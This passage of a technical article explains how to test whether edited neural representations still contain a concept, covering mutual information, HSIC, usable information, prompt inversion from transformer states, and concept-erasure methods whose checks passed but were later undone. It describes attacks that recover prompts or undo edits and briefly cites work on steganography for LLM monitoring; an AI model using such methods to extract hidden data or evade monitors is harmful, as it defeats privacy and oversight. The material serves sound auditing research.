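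They also study a simpler alternative, the *neural dependence statistic*. A network learns a score f(R, Z) that should be higher for real pairs than for shuffled ones. The statistic is the average score on new examples, and a permutation test sets the threshold. An ordinary probe is a special case in which f is the log of the probability the probe assigns to the correct concept value. An auditor who trains a probe, fixes it and then compares its loss on real and shuffled labels from new data is therefore running a valid independence test.

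Xu and colleagues got better results by training f to maximise a lower bound on mutual information than by training it to maximise the test's estimated power, which they had expected to work best. They attribute this to their power formula, which assumes a fixed threshold, whereas the permutation test's threshold changes with the sample. Learned HSIC kernels were the most reliable method overall.

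A learned test can also find nothing because training failed. In the cell construction, 10,000 training examples give no information about the coin tosses for cells that none of the examples fall in. Even for smoother concepts, the network or dataset may be too small, or the training too short. An auditor can check for some of these failures by running the same training procedure on a copy of the representation with a known nonlinear signal added. If the procedure misses that signal, its failure to find the concept is weak evidence that the representation lacks it.

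## Mutual information and usable information

Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about the concept Z for a reader who sees the representation R, knows exactly how R and Z depend on each other, and has unlimited computing power. It does not depend on a chosen family of functions for comparing two groups, as kernel and distance tests do, or on how well training went, as a learned test does.

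The standard measure of uncertainty is *entropy*. If Z is 1 with probability p, its entropy is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit when p = ½ and 0 when the value is certain. A reader who sees the vector r revises p to P(Z = 1 | R = r). With H(Z) for the entropy before seeing R and H(Z | R) for the average entropy afterwards, the mutual information is

I(R; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | R).

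### A limit on every reader

Fano's inequality turns mutual information into a limit on accuracy. Suppose Z is balanced and a reader computes a guess from R that is wrong with probability e. Anyone who knows the guess is uncertain only about whether it is wrong, so at most h(e) bits of uncertainty remain. But the guess is a function of R, so it cannot leave less uncertainty than R itself does. Therefore

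h(e) ≥ H(Z | R) = 1 − I(R; Z).

If the mutual information is 0.01 bits, h(e) is at least 0.99, so e is at least 44.1%. No probe can then exceed about 56% accuracy, whatever its architecture or training time. Simai and colleagues use the general form of the inequality, which adds e · log₂(k − 1) to the left-hand side for a concept with k values.

The best reader's accuracy is also at least ½ + I/2, because h(e) ≥ 2e for error rates e up to ½.

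| Mutual information (bits) | Best reader's accuracy, at least | Best reader's accuracy, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.05% | 51.9% |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 55.9% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 68.4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 89.0% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

An upper bound on mutual information is therefore the strongest claim a developer can make short of independence. It applies to readers that nobody has built yet and, by the data-processing inequality, to everything later layers compute from R.

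The bound is an average, however, so a representation that reveals the concept with certainty for 1% of people and nothing about anyone else also has 0.01 bits of mutual information. Readers may also combine several representations. If each of 100 representations independently gives the right answer with probability 55.9%, a majority vote is right about 88% of the time. For a rare concept, 0.01 bits can be nearly all the information about it. A condition that affects one person in a thousand has an entropy of only 0.0114 bits, so a developer should report the bound next to H(Z).

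In the parity example, the mutual information is 1 bit for every d, even at d = 768, where distance correlation and the maximum mean discrepancy are almost zero.

### Re-encoding, and why HSIC is not a substitute

If h is an invertible function, h(R) has the same mutual information with Z as R does, because by the data-processing inequality neither h nor its inverse can add information about Z. A developer therefore cannot lower mutual information by rescaling, rotating or whitening the representation, and anyone who works out the inverse can undo such an edit.

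Mutual information ignores distances, so it can be large even if the vectors differ very little. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019) treat this as a drawback in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, because a network that learns by maximising mutual information may pick up a few small details and ignore the rest of the input. For a claim that a representation lacks some information, this property is an advantage, because mutual information includes everything the representation encodes about a concept, even in the fifteenth decimal place.

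HSIC lacks this invariance, and Simai and colleagues use that fact to show that no formula can convert an HSIC value into mutual information. They take two pairs of variables with different mutual information, such as Gaussian pairs with different correlations. Shrinking one variable in a pair moves HSIC with a fixed Gaussian kernel continuously towards zero but leaves the mutual information unchanged, so they can choose the two scales to give both pairs the same HSIC.

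The parity example, with d = 2 and a kernel bandwidth of 1, shows how large the difference can be. Take two representations:

- In the first, R₁ and R₂ determine Z exactly, but somebody has divided both coordinates by 10.
- In the second, the coordinates have their original scale, but the parity rule gives the right value of Z only 51.1% of the time.

Both representations have an HSIC of about 0.000025, but the mutual information is 1 bit in the first and 0.0004 bits in the second. An auditor who accepted representations with an HSIC below some small threshold would treat the two alike.

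### Language models keep the whole prompt

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that a decoder-only transformer, the usual design of a text-generating model, almost surely maps different prompts to different vectors. Each vector is the final representation at the last token, from which the model predicts the next token. This result largely determines what mutual information can show about ordinary language models.

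The proof assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length and *real-analytic* components, which are functions that equal their own power series near every point. Common activation functions such as GELU qualify. It has three steps:

1. Fix two prompts and consider the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is analytic, so it is zero either for all weights or only on a set of volume zero.
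2. Rule out the first case by finding weights that separate the prompts. If they differ at an earlier position, for example, one attention head can copy the token at that position into the last vector.
3. Show that training cannot move the weights into the exceptional set. The starting weights come from a distribution with a density, and a step of gradient descent does not squeeze a region of positive volume into a set of volume zero.

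Because there are finitely many prompts, the result holds for all pairs of prompts at once, after any finite number of steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Someone could still build a model that violates the result, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. The theorem does not cover encoder models such as BERT, which many erasure experiments use.

Nikolaou and colleagues then looked for collisions among the vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six models and found none. In a second search, they took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. They again found no collisions, this time among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

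They also recovered prompts with an algorithm, SipIt, which needs the model's weights and the vectors at every position of one layer. It works from left to right, trying candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed vector. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's vectors, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Recovery from the last vector alone must be possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

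If the vector determines the prompt, it also determines everything the prompt determines. So in an unedited model, I(R; Z) equals H(Z) whenever the prompt determines the concept. If the prompt gives only hints, as it might about the writer's gender, R contains exactly as much information about Z as the text does. Mutual information is therefore the same at every layer where the theorem holds, and a claim that an unedited layer "does not contain" something in the prompt can be true only for a restricted class of readers. Nikolaou and colleagues likewise argue that a failed probe does not indicate missing information.

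When the concept is the right answer to a question, the question determines that answer, so even a model with random weights has the maximum mutual information with it. A mutual-information score for unlearning is therefore informative only if it restricts how information can be read from the representation.

### Projection, noise and rounding

After LEACE, the minimal linear erasure, removes a direction from a real model's vectors, the edited vectors almost certainly still determine the prompt in exact arithmetic. LEACE merges two prompts only if their vectors differ only along the direction it removes. That happened in the four-vector example, where the groups differed by a pure shift, but it would be a coincidence among a real model's prompts.

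A deterministic edit can achieve independence only if it merges prompts on a large scale, so that every edited vector comes from both groups in the same proportions as the groups have overall.

Gradient descent is unlikely to produce such merging by itself. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the theorem to any smooth training rule that never maps a region of positive volume to one of zero volume, which in exact arithmetic includes the common optimiser Adam. Under those assumptions, training a transformer with a smooth penalty on HSIC can lower HSIC but cannot make two prompts share a vector. The guarantee may fail if training uses hard clipping or low-precision updates.

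Random noise does remove information, and no later computation can restore it. Adding independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the two informative coordinates of the parity example lowers the best reader's accuracy from 100% to 73%. A standard deviation of 3 lowers it to 53%.

Noise also provides a guarantee that requires no knowledge of the concept. Suppose a developer adds independent Gaussian noise to each of d coordinates, and the variance of the signal is on average s times the variance of the noise. The noisy vector then has at most

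(d/2) · log₂(1 + s)

bits of mutual information with the input or anything computed from it. For 768 coordinates and noise as strong as the signal, the limit is 384 bits, far too many to protect a one-bit concept. Lowering it to 0.01 bits requires noise with about 235 times the standard deviation of the signal, which would leave almost nothing useful in the representation.

Small enough errors in a representation remove no information. Von Strauss proves that all the vectors remain distinct if each moves by less than half the smallest distance between any two of them. Similarly, SipIt is guaranteed to recover the prompt exactly if the error at each position is less than half the smallest distance between the vectors of competing tokens.

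Rounding is an error of this kind, so its effect depends on how coarse it is. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues point out in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* that real transformers work with a finite number of bits. GPT-2 Small accepts up to 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about 2^15,992 full-length prompts. A vector of 768 16-bit numbers can take at most 2^12,288 values. At that precision, some prompts must share the same vector, although most possible prompts are gibberish.

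Collisions are rare among natural texts. Von Strauss compared up to 100,000 texts in models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen families and found no collisions at 16-bit precision or after rounding the representations to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a small number, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none when they rounded the *weights* to 4 bits, but this changes the function that the model computes without rounding its output to the same degree. Rare collisions also remove little information, because a representation's mutual information with a binary concept falls by at most the share of prompts that collide. If one prompt in 10,000 collides, the loss is at most 0.0001 bits.

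Some prompts become indistinguishable in practice. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) studied pairs of sequences that are identical except that one repeats the last token once more. They proved that if positional information fades with distance, the two final vectors become arbitrarily close as the sequences grow, until 16-bit numbers can no longer separate them. This doesn't contradict the injectivity theorem, which guarantees that the vectors differ but sets no minimum difference. The stored vector can therefore lack the exact number of repetitions. But this kind of loss depends on unusual prompts, and nobody can use it to remove chosen information, such as gender or a hazardous fact.

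### Estimates bound mutual information from the wrong side

An auditor usually has to estimate mutual information from samples, most simply with a probe. The probe's average log loss on new data, in bits, can fall below H(Z | R) only by chance, so subtracting the loss from H(Z) gives a lower bound on I(R; Z).

*Variational estimators* extend this idea to concepts with many values, including whole inputs. Like the neural dependence statistic from the previous section, they rely on a network that gives each pair (r, z) a score f(r, z). One such estimator, InfoNCE, takes a batch of K real pairs and averages

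log [ exp f(rᵢ, zᵢ) / mean over j of exp f(rᵢ, zⱼ) ].

Xu, Liu and Sutherland show that shuffling the pairs does not change the sum of the denominators in InfoNCE, so a permutation test on InfoNCE reduces to one on the neural dependence statistic. The same is true of several related estimators, including MINE (the Mutual Information Neural Estimator).

These quantities are lower bounds, so a positive value shows that information is present once a permutation test has ruled out chance. A value of zero shows only that this network found none, so a claim of absence needs an upper bound.

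The coin-toss construction from the previous section implies that samples alone cannot provide a useful upper bound on mutual information. In that construction, the representation determines the concept, but the samples look almost exactly like independent data. An upper bound that is valid for every distribution must allow for this case. When R is continuous, the bound will therefore nearly always be 1 bit for a balanced concept, even if R and Z are independent. A useful upper bound requires something beyond the sample, such as known noise or an assumption about smoothness.

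Lower bounds have a limit of their own, which matters for whole inputs. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any procedure that computes a lower bound from N samples and is correct with 99% probability for every distribution. They prove that for N of at least 50, its result is at most

2 ln N + 5 nats

with probability at least 96%, whatever the true value.

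The proof replaces the true distribution with a simpler one. It keeps the most probable outcomes, a few times N² of them, and spreads the remaining probability evenly over an equal number of others. These added outcomes are so rare that a sample of N will almost never contain one twice, so the sample looks the same under both distributions. But the simpler distribution has so few outcomes that its entropy is only about 2 ln N plus a constant. Mutual information cannot exceed entropy, so a valid lower bound for the simpler distribution must stay below that value.

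With a million samples, the limit is about 47 bits. A prompt of 20 random GPT-2 tokens has 312 bits of entropy, and certifying that a representation contains all 312 bits would take around 10^46 samples. SipIt recovered all 100 of its 20-token test prompts exactly, including about ten made of random tokens. This is consistent with the limit because the limit applies only to methods that assume nothing about the prompt distribution, and an auditor who generates the prompts knows that distribution.

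A low estimate of mutual information can falsely reassure a developer who wants to hide whole images or texts. InfoNCE estimates cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, so a batch of 1,024 gives at most 10 bits even if the representation is a perfect copy of the input. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, note that another common estimator avoids this ceiling but has a variance that grows at least exponentially with the true mutual information. McAllester and Stratos found an error in the original proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples. They propose estimating two entropies separately and subtracting them, which can give realistic values when the mutual information is large but provides neither an upper nor a lower bound.

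None of this limits lower bounds for a binary concept, because the mutual information cannot exceed 1 bit and McAllester and Stratos's limit is already about 18 bits at 50 samples. The difficulty for a binary concept is the lack of a useful upper bound.

### How many samples a complete test needs

An auditor can ask for less than an estimate and test whether I(R; Z) is zero or at least ε. Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025), in *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, determined the number of samples that this requires if both variables have finitely many values. If R has A values and Z has C, with A at least as large as C, the number is

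min( A^(3/4) C^(1/4) / ε, A^(2/3) C^(1/3) / ε^(4/3) ),

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Their test succeeds with probability at least 2/3 for every distribution, and no test can do so with substantially fewer samples.

To apply this to the parity example, we keep only the sign of each coordinate, so R has 2^d values and Z has two. The values in the table omit the formula's hidden factors, so only their orders of magnitude are meaningful.

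| Coordinates d | Samples for ε = 1 bit | Samples for ε = 0.01 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 20,000 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 4 million |
| 30 | 1 million | 600 million |
| 768 | 10^154 | 10^157 |

These are the numbers of examples needed to detect every possible dependence. With 768 coordinates, an auditor who suspects a product of two coordinates needs only about 30 examples. A test that assumes nothing needs too many examples to be practical for a representation of realistic size, so every practical test limits the reader, whether or not the auditor says so.

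### Usable information

Usable information makes the limit explicit. Xu, Zhao and colleagues start with a *predictive family* V, a set of predictors that each turn a representation into a probability for every concept value. The family must also let the reader ignore R. Whenever some predictor in V can output a certain forecast, V must contain one that always outputs it. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest expected log loss that any member of V achieves:

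H_V(Z | R) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f(R)(Z)].

H_V(Z) is the lowest loss without access to R, and the usable information, also called V-information, is the difference

I_V(R → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | R).

Usable information is never negative, and it is zero for every V if R and Z are independent. As long as V contains every constant forecast, widening V can raise the usable information but never lower it, up to the limit I(R; Z).

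Several earlier measures are special cases of usable information. If V contains all functions, usable information is mutual information. If V contains the logistic probes, it is zero exactly when R linearly guards Z, the condition that LEACE enforces. If Z is numerical and V contains linear predictions with Gaussian errors of fixed size, Xu, Zhao and colleagues show that it equals the variance in Z that a linear regression explains, which is R² times the variance of Z.

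In the parity example, the value depends entirely on the family.

| Predictors in V | Usable information |
|---|---|
| Logistic probes on the coordinates | 0 |
| One probability above a linear threshold, another below it | 0.31 bits |
| Logistic probes that also see products of two coordinates | 1 bit |
| Networks with one hidden layer of two units | 1 bit |
| All functions | 1 bit |

Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues give the example of text encrypted with RSA. A reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it using only the public key, so the encrypted text has the same mutual information with any label as the original. A practical language classifier can predict almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it. In the parity example, the two hidden units that compute |R₁ + R₂|/2 raise the information available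 to a logistic probe from 0 to 1 bit. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that such increases do not violate the data-processing inequality, because the computation creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

A claim about usable information therefore doesn't necessarily hold for later layers. If a model passes R through three more layers before applying a linear classifier, V has to contain those three layers followed by a linear classifier.

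In the parity example, logistic probes have no usable information, yet a linear threshold is right 75% of the time. Fano's limit holds for the predictors in V only if V also contains, for each of their decision rules, forecasts that assign one probability when the rule outputs yes and another when it outputs no. The second row of the table meets this condition, and its 0.31 bits limit accuracy to about 82%. The actual best is 75%.

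### Estimating usable information

A trained probe is one member of V, so its expected loss on new data cannot be lower than that of the best member of V. H(Z) minus the probe's held-out loss therefore estimates usable information from below. The estimate is too low if training failed or the training sample was small.

Using the training loss instead gives an overestimate. The lowest loss on a sample is, on average, below the true loss of every predictor in V, so H(Z) minus that loss is too high on average. *Ordered V-information Growth* (2025) reports this bias even for small families such as shallow networks. It corrects for the bias by subtracting the value obtained on independent variables, but this can produce an underestimate for complex families.

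Training a logistic probe reliably finds the lowest loss, so the usable information lies, on average, between the estimates from the training data and from new data. If a representation with 768 coordinates is independent of the concept and the auditor has 10,000 training examples, the estimates are about 0.055 bits on the training data and −0.055 bits on new data. With 100,000 examples, the range shrinks to about ±0.006 bits. The auditor needs data that the developer did not use to fit LEACE, because the training estimate on the developer's data is zero by construction.

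Xu, Zhao and colleagues prove a two-sided guarantee. If every log-probability lies between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the estimate from N examples is within

4 · (Rademacher complexity of V) + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

of the true usable information. The Rademacher complexity measures how well V can fit random labels on a sample of that size, and it typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The result provides what no sample can provide for mutual information, an upper bound without any assumption about how Z depends on R.

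The guarantee requires a large sample. If all predicted probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9, the second term alone is 0.18 bits for 10,000 examples at 95% confidence, and reducing it to 0.01 bits takes more than three million examples. The first term can be far larger for a big neural network, and finding the best network in V is an unsolved optimisation problem. The guarantee is therefore most useful for simple families, but these exclude most attackers.

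### Choosing between them for a safety claim

The best argument for mutual information is that methods for extracting information from a representation improve after it is published. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, searched for the ten-token prompts behind GPT-2's last-layer vectors. They recovered 35% of the prompts exactly with up to 600 optimisation steps and 100 candidates per token, and 97.5% with up to 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. Someone who had tested only the weaker attack could have reported limited leakage, and the report would have become wrong even though the vectors had not changed. A hospital that releases representations of its patients' scans cannot recall them when a better attack appears, but it does not need to if the mutual information is near zero.

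The argument for usable information starts from public-key encryption. Measured by mutual information, an encrypted message still contains its plain text, so no such scheme could count as safe. Banks and governments rely on these schemes anyway because they care about what an opponent can compute. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) take the same view in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, which generalises usable information to hidden messages. Usable information can also differ between layers of an unedited language model, while mutual information has the same maximal value at every layer.

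But few claims about representations meet the standard set by encryption. Cryptographers define V as every algorithm that runs in feasible time, and they tie a scheme's security to a mathematical problem that many people have tried and failed to solve. The usual claim that a representation lacks a concept rests on the few probes that the auditor had time to train, and no hard problem prevents a reader from recovering the concept. To justify similar confidence, V would have to include the attacks that a determined reader could carry out with the labelled data and computing power they might have.

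Mutual information is the better measure for a representation that will be released irreversibly, provided that the developer can prove a bound on it from how the edit works, for example from adding noise of known strength. Usable information is easier to establish and closer to the actual risk when the representation stays inside a system and the developer controls which programs read it.

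## Concept removal that passed its check and was then reversed

Researchers have repeatedly reported that an edit removed a concept that a stronger test later recovered. A check can pass for three reasons while the concept is still present. The probes may be unable to express the function that reveals the concept, like the linear probe in the parity example. Training may fail to find that function even though the probes can express it. Or the edit may be reversible, so anyone who knows how it works can restore the original representation. An auditor can guard against these failures by trying a wider class of probes, training them better, and attempting to undo the edit.

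### Linear checks

An early case concerned word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector. Developers had tried to debias them by removing each word's component along a gender direction, such as the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". They checked the result by measuring how much of that component remained. In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Gonen and Goldberg showed that a nonlinear classifier could still tell which words had originally had a male bias and which a female one. Words with the same original bias had stayed close to each other.

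LEACE, the minimal linear edit, is a cleaner example because it makes the linear check pass exactly on the data used to fit it. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) applied LEACE to middle-layer representations from 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters to erase three concepts: sycophancy (agreeing with the user), gender in biographies, and the safety of a response. They then trained a new small neural network to predict each concept. The table gives its accuracy on held-out examples, averaged over the models.

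| Concept | Always guessing the majority | After LEACE | After LEACE and covariance projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% |
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% |

The last column shows the results of adding a second edit. LEACE makes the two groups' means equal, but their variances can still differ, so the second edit deletes the two directions along which the variances differ most. In Mistral-7B, the second edit lowered the network's accuracy on sycophancy from 92.0% to the majority rate of 55.1%. The network had therefore relied almost entirely on differences in variance, which a quadratic probe can detect but a linear probe cannot. Gender and safety remained predictable after both edits, so a quadratic check would not have been enough for them.

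### The adversary used in training

Adversarial training is meant to remove nonlinear information too. A second network, the adversary, is trained to predict the concept from the encoder's representation, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), Elazar and Goldberg trained encoders this way until the adversary did no better than chance. A new classifier trained on the finished representations still recovered the demographic attributes.

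During adversarial training, the encoder changes at every step, so the adversary must keep adapting, while the encoder is trained only against the current adversary. A new classifier with the same architecture can succeed where the adversary failed because it trains on a fixed representation for as long as necessary. The adversary's failure is therefore due to its training rather than its architecture. Later studies generally measure leakage with new probes for this reason.

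### Obliviator

In Obliviator, Akbari and colleagues balance the reduction of HSIC against usefulness. Let R be the original representation, R̃ the edited one and Y the label of a task that the representation should still support, such as a person's profession. An encoder learns to minimise

HSIC(R̃, Z) − w₁ · HSIC(R̃, R) − w₂ · HSIC(R̃, Rᵢ) − w₃ · HSIC(R̃, Y),

where Rᵢ is the encoder's input in the current round and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are weights. The first term removes the concept and the others preserve useful information. A developer without task labels drops the last term.

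HSIC adds up many separate squared covariances, so the encoder can lose a weak one to improve the total. Some task information may barely show in the covariance with Y but clearly in the covariance with R. Akbari and colleagues therefore keep all three preserving terms when they have task labels.

Between rounds, Obliviator solves an eigenvalue problem to find functions of R̃ that covary strongly with R, Rᵢ and Y but have zero covariance with the concept on the training data. The outputs of these functions become the next round's input. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single encoder on the same objective instead of repeating these rounds, accuracy on gender fell at first and then oscillated without reaching chance.

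They tested the method on three datasets. BIAS IN BIOS contains biographies. The concept is gender, and the task is to predict which of 28 professions the person has. DIAL-MENTION and DIAL-SENTIMENT contain tweets, with the writer's dialect (African-American or Standard American English) as a stand-in for race. The task in DIAL-MENTION is to predict whether the tweet mentions another user, and in DIAL-SENTIMENT whether it is happy or sad. For each edit, they trained a neural network three times and a support vector machine with seven settings, and reported the highest of the ten accuracies.

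Obliviator lowered this accuracy to about chance on every dataset. The earlier methods in the comparison included INLP, adversarial training, a kernel method (kSAL) and two methods that spread out the vectors within each group (FaRM and KRaM). The table shows how far above chance the best of them stayed.

| Dataset | BERT fine-tuned on the task | Original BERT |
|---|---|---|
| DIAL-MENTION | 12 points | 12 points |
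| DIAL-SENTIMENT | 13 points | 9 points |
| BIAS IN BIOS | 14 points | 8 points |

FaRM and KRaM had looked better under a weaker check. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) applied both to original BERT representations of the same biographies and measured leakage with a neural network from the standard scikit-learn software library. The network predicted gender with 58.8% accuracy after FaRM and 56.4% after KRaM, about 5 and 3 points above chance (53.5%). Akbari and colleagues found accuracy at least 8 points above chance for every earlier method. The two groups trained the edits separately, so the probes may not explain the whole difference.

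### A neural probe at chance, a support vector machine at 80%

An experiment with a simplified Obliviator shows why it helps to use more than one kind of probe. Akbari and colleagues trained a single encoder with four hidden layers and no further rounds. The neural probes then predicted the concept no better than chance, but a support vector machine predicted it with about 80% accuracy.

A support vector machine fits a linear boundary in a kernel's feature space. Its training problem is convex, so training cannot end at a poor local solution, as it can with a neural network. This one had a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of about 0.22, narrow enough to separate small clusters.

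Akbari and colleagues then applied the eigenvalue step to the same representation, which reduced its dimension, and retrained the neural probes. This time the probes did about as well as the support vector machine. The step computes its output from the representation alone, so it cannot have added information about the concept. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the neural probes had failed at first because they were hard to train. But the eigenvalue step is itself nonlinear, so the probes may have improved because the step and a probe together can represent more functions than a probe alone. Either way, an auditor with only neural probes would have certified a representation that still revealed the concept.

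One result from Avitan and colleagues avoids this ambiguity. For gender in the model Gemma-3-12B, their network scored 53.9% after LEACE, exactly the majority rate, but 60.6% after the covariance projection. Deleting directions cannot add information, and the network's first layer could have deleted them itself, so a well-trained network would have scored at least as high before the projection as after it. The test set had 2,400 examples, so sampling error cannot plausibly explain the 6.7-point rise. The 53.9% score therefore reflects failed training, although it would have passed as perfect removal.

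Low accuracy on the *training* data does not show that the information is gone either. Akbari and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers on the representation at successive stages of erasure, and even its training accuracy fell to near chance. They take this as evidence that the two groups had come to overlap, but accuracy would also fall if the representation made the network hard to train. Their results with support vector machines are better evidence because those models train reliably.

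### The conditional autoencoder

Simai and colleagues use HSIC only to remove the concept and preserve the rest by reconstruction. Their encoder turns R into a code R̃ of 512 numbers, and a decoder tries to reconstruct R from the code and the concept value. Training minimises

mean squared reconstruction error + λ · HSIC(R̃, Z).

The decoder receives the concept value separately, so the code does not need to contain it, and the HSIC term penalises the encoder if it does. The method needs no task labels.

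Their main theorem describes an ideal outcome of this training. It has four premises:

- The representation is R = f(U, Z), where U stands for everything except the concept, and f never gives the same vector for two different pairs (U, Z).
- U and Z are independent.
- The decoder reconstructs R exactly from R̃ and Z.
- R̃ and Z are independent.

The conclusion is that I(R; R̃) = H(U), and that no other deterministic edit independent of Z retains more information about R. The proof is short if the variables have finitely many values. Because R̃ is a function of R, and independent of Z, the chain rule for mutual information gives

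I(R; R̃) = H(R | Z) − H(R | R̃, Z).

Exact reconstruction makes the last term zero. Once Z is fixed, R and U determine each other, so the first two premises imply that H(R | Z) = H(U).

The parity example with d = 2 meets all four premises. Let U = R₁, and let the edit keep R₁ and delete R₂. R₁ is independent of the concept, and a decoder that knows both R₁ and Z can recover R₂, which equals R₁ if Z = 1 and −R₁ otherwise. Of the two bits in the original representation, the edit removes the one that reveals parity.

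The theorem assumes that the code is independent of the concept, so it doesn't show that training removes the concept. It proves only that the edit loses no other information.

The training penalty also doesn't depend on a code's length, because Simai and colleagues scale each code to length 1 before computing HSIC. Even if the penalty were zero in the population, the length could still reveal the concept unless the developer scales the published codes to length 1 too.

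They report no sign of a large leak of this or any other kind. They tested the codes with three other kinds of probe in addition to the network with five hidden layers used for the main results. One of the three predicts the concept from the nearest codes in the training data.

| Probe | BIAS IN BIOS (gender) | DIAL-MENTION (race) | DIAL-SENTIMENT (race) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the majority | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
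| Neural network, four layers | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Support vector machine | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

The best probe differs between datasets. On DIAL-MENTION, an auditor who used only the neural network would have reported leakage of 2.8 points, while nearest neighbours found 7.2. By Fano's inequality, an accuracy of 57.3% on a balanced concept requires at least 0.015 bits of mutual information, so the code is close to independent of race but, unless the result is due to sampling error, not fully independent.

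### What the permutation tests detected

Simai and colleagues also tested independence with HSIC on held-out tweets. They drew 20 non-overlapping subsamples of each size and ran a permutation test on each subsample, with a 5% false-alarm rate. With the original BERT representations, all 20 tests rejected independence at every sample size. The table shows how many tests rejected it with the edited codes.

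| Dataset | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL-MENTION | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| DIAL-SENTIMENT | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

If the codes were independent of race, about one test in 20 would reject by chance at any sample size. Four or more rejections in 20 tests would occur about 1.6% of the time, and 13 or more less than once in a trillion. The theorem's fourth premise is therefore false for the DIAL-MENTION code and, by the same reasoning, for the DIAL-SENTIMENT code.

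An auditor with 1,000 tweets would probably have concluded that the code does not depend on race, although it does. The test rejected independence in none of 20 runs at that sample size, so its power was below 14%, with 95% confidence. At that power, at least 86% of such audits would miss the dependence.

Simai and colleagues say the remaining dependence takes thousands of samples to detect, and they report that the edit lowered held-out HSIC at least 84-fold on DIAL-MENTION. Neither fact limits what a reader can learn from the representation, because a small HSIC does not imply small mutual information.

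The DIAL-SENTIMENT result also shows that accuracy can miss leakage. All three probes in the earlier table came within about a point of the majority rate there, yet half of the largest permutation tests rejected independence. Both findings can hold when the concept is unbalanced. Suppose that half of the codes imply a 24% chance that the tweet is in African-American English and the other half a 49.9% chance. The most accurate guess is then always Standard American English, so no probe can beat the majority rate. But the codes carry about 0.05 bits of information about race, which a probe scored by log loss would detect.

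The permutation tests do not check the theorem's other independence premise, that U is independent of Z, because nobody observes U. Simai and colleagues call this premise idealised. It is false for BIAS IN BIOS if U includes a person's profession, because the share of women differs between professions. They studied such violations in a simulation with a three-coordinate U and a concept with four values. As they made the concept depend more strongly on the first coordinate of U, a probe's accuracy on the concept stayed at chance. The code gradually lost information about the first coordinate but kept the other two almost intact. Violating the premise therefore mainly makes the code less useful rather than causing leakage, which is dependence between the code and Z.

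The autoencoder also fails to reconstruct its inputs exactly. When Simai and colleagues passed the final-layer states of the language model Qwen2.5-7B through it and generated text from the reconstructions, the text was unusable. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Reconstructing the states without changing any concept did similar damage.

### Undoing an invertible edit

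An invertible edit cannot remove information, but it can make the concept harder for a probe to learn. Simai and colleagues measured the difference using Qwen2.5-7B's states for toxic and non-toxic prompts, comparing their autoencoder with three edits that steer a model away from toxicity. Two, mean matching and activation addition, shift the states by a fixed vector. The third, MiMiC, uses an affine map (a matrix multiplication and a shift) to match the means and covariances of the two groups.

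They trained new probes on the edited states, then applied each edit's inverse and trained new probes again. Chance is 50%.

| Edit | Accuracy on edited states | Accuracy after undoing the edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | not applicable |
| Mean matching | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Activation addition | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| MiMiC | 71.3% | 84.9% |
| Conditional autoencoder | 77.1% | 77.1% (no inverse) |

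Before the inversion, MiMiC appeared to be the best eraser. A prompt's topic alone predicts toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, so MiMiC seemed to have removed all information about toxicity except what can be predicted from the topic. Inverting the edit brought accuracy almost back to its level on the original states.

A neural network's first layer can carry out any affine map, including the inverse of MiMiC's, so the same network could have matched the 84.9% on the edited states without being given the edit, if training had found the right weights. An attacker who knows the edit doesn't have to search for those weights, so an auditor should assume that attackers know how the edit works.

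Mean matching and activation addition made toxicity easier to predict than it was from the original states. Shifting every state by the same amount could not have done this, because a retrained probe can compensate for it. The edits must have moved toxic and non-toxic states differently, and a probe can use that difference to predict the label.

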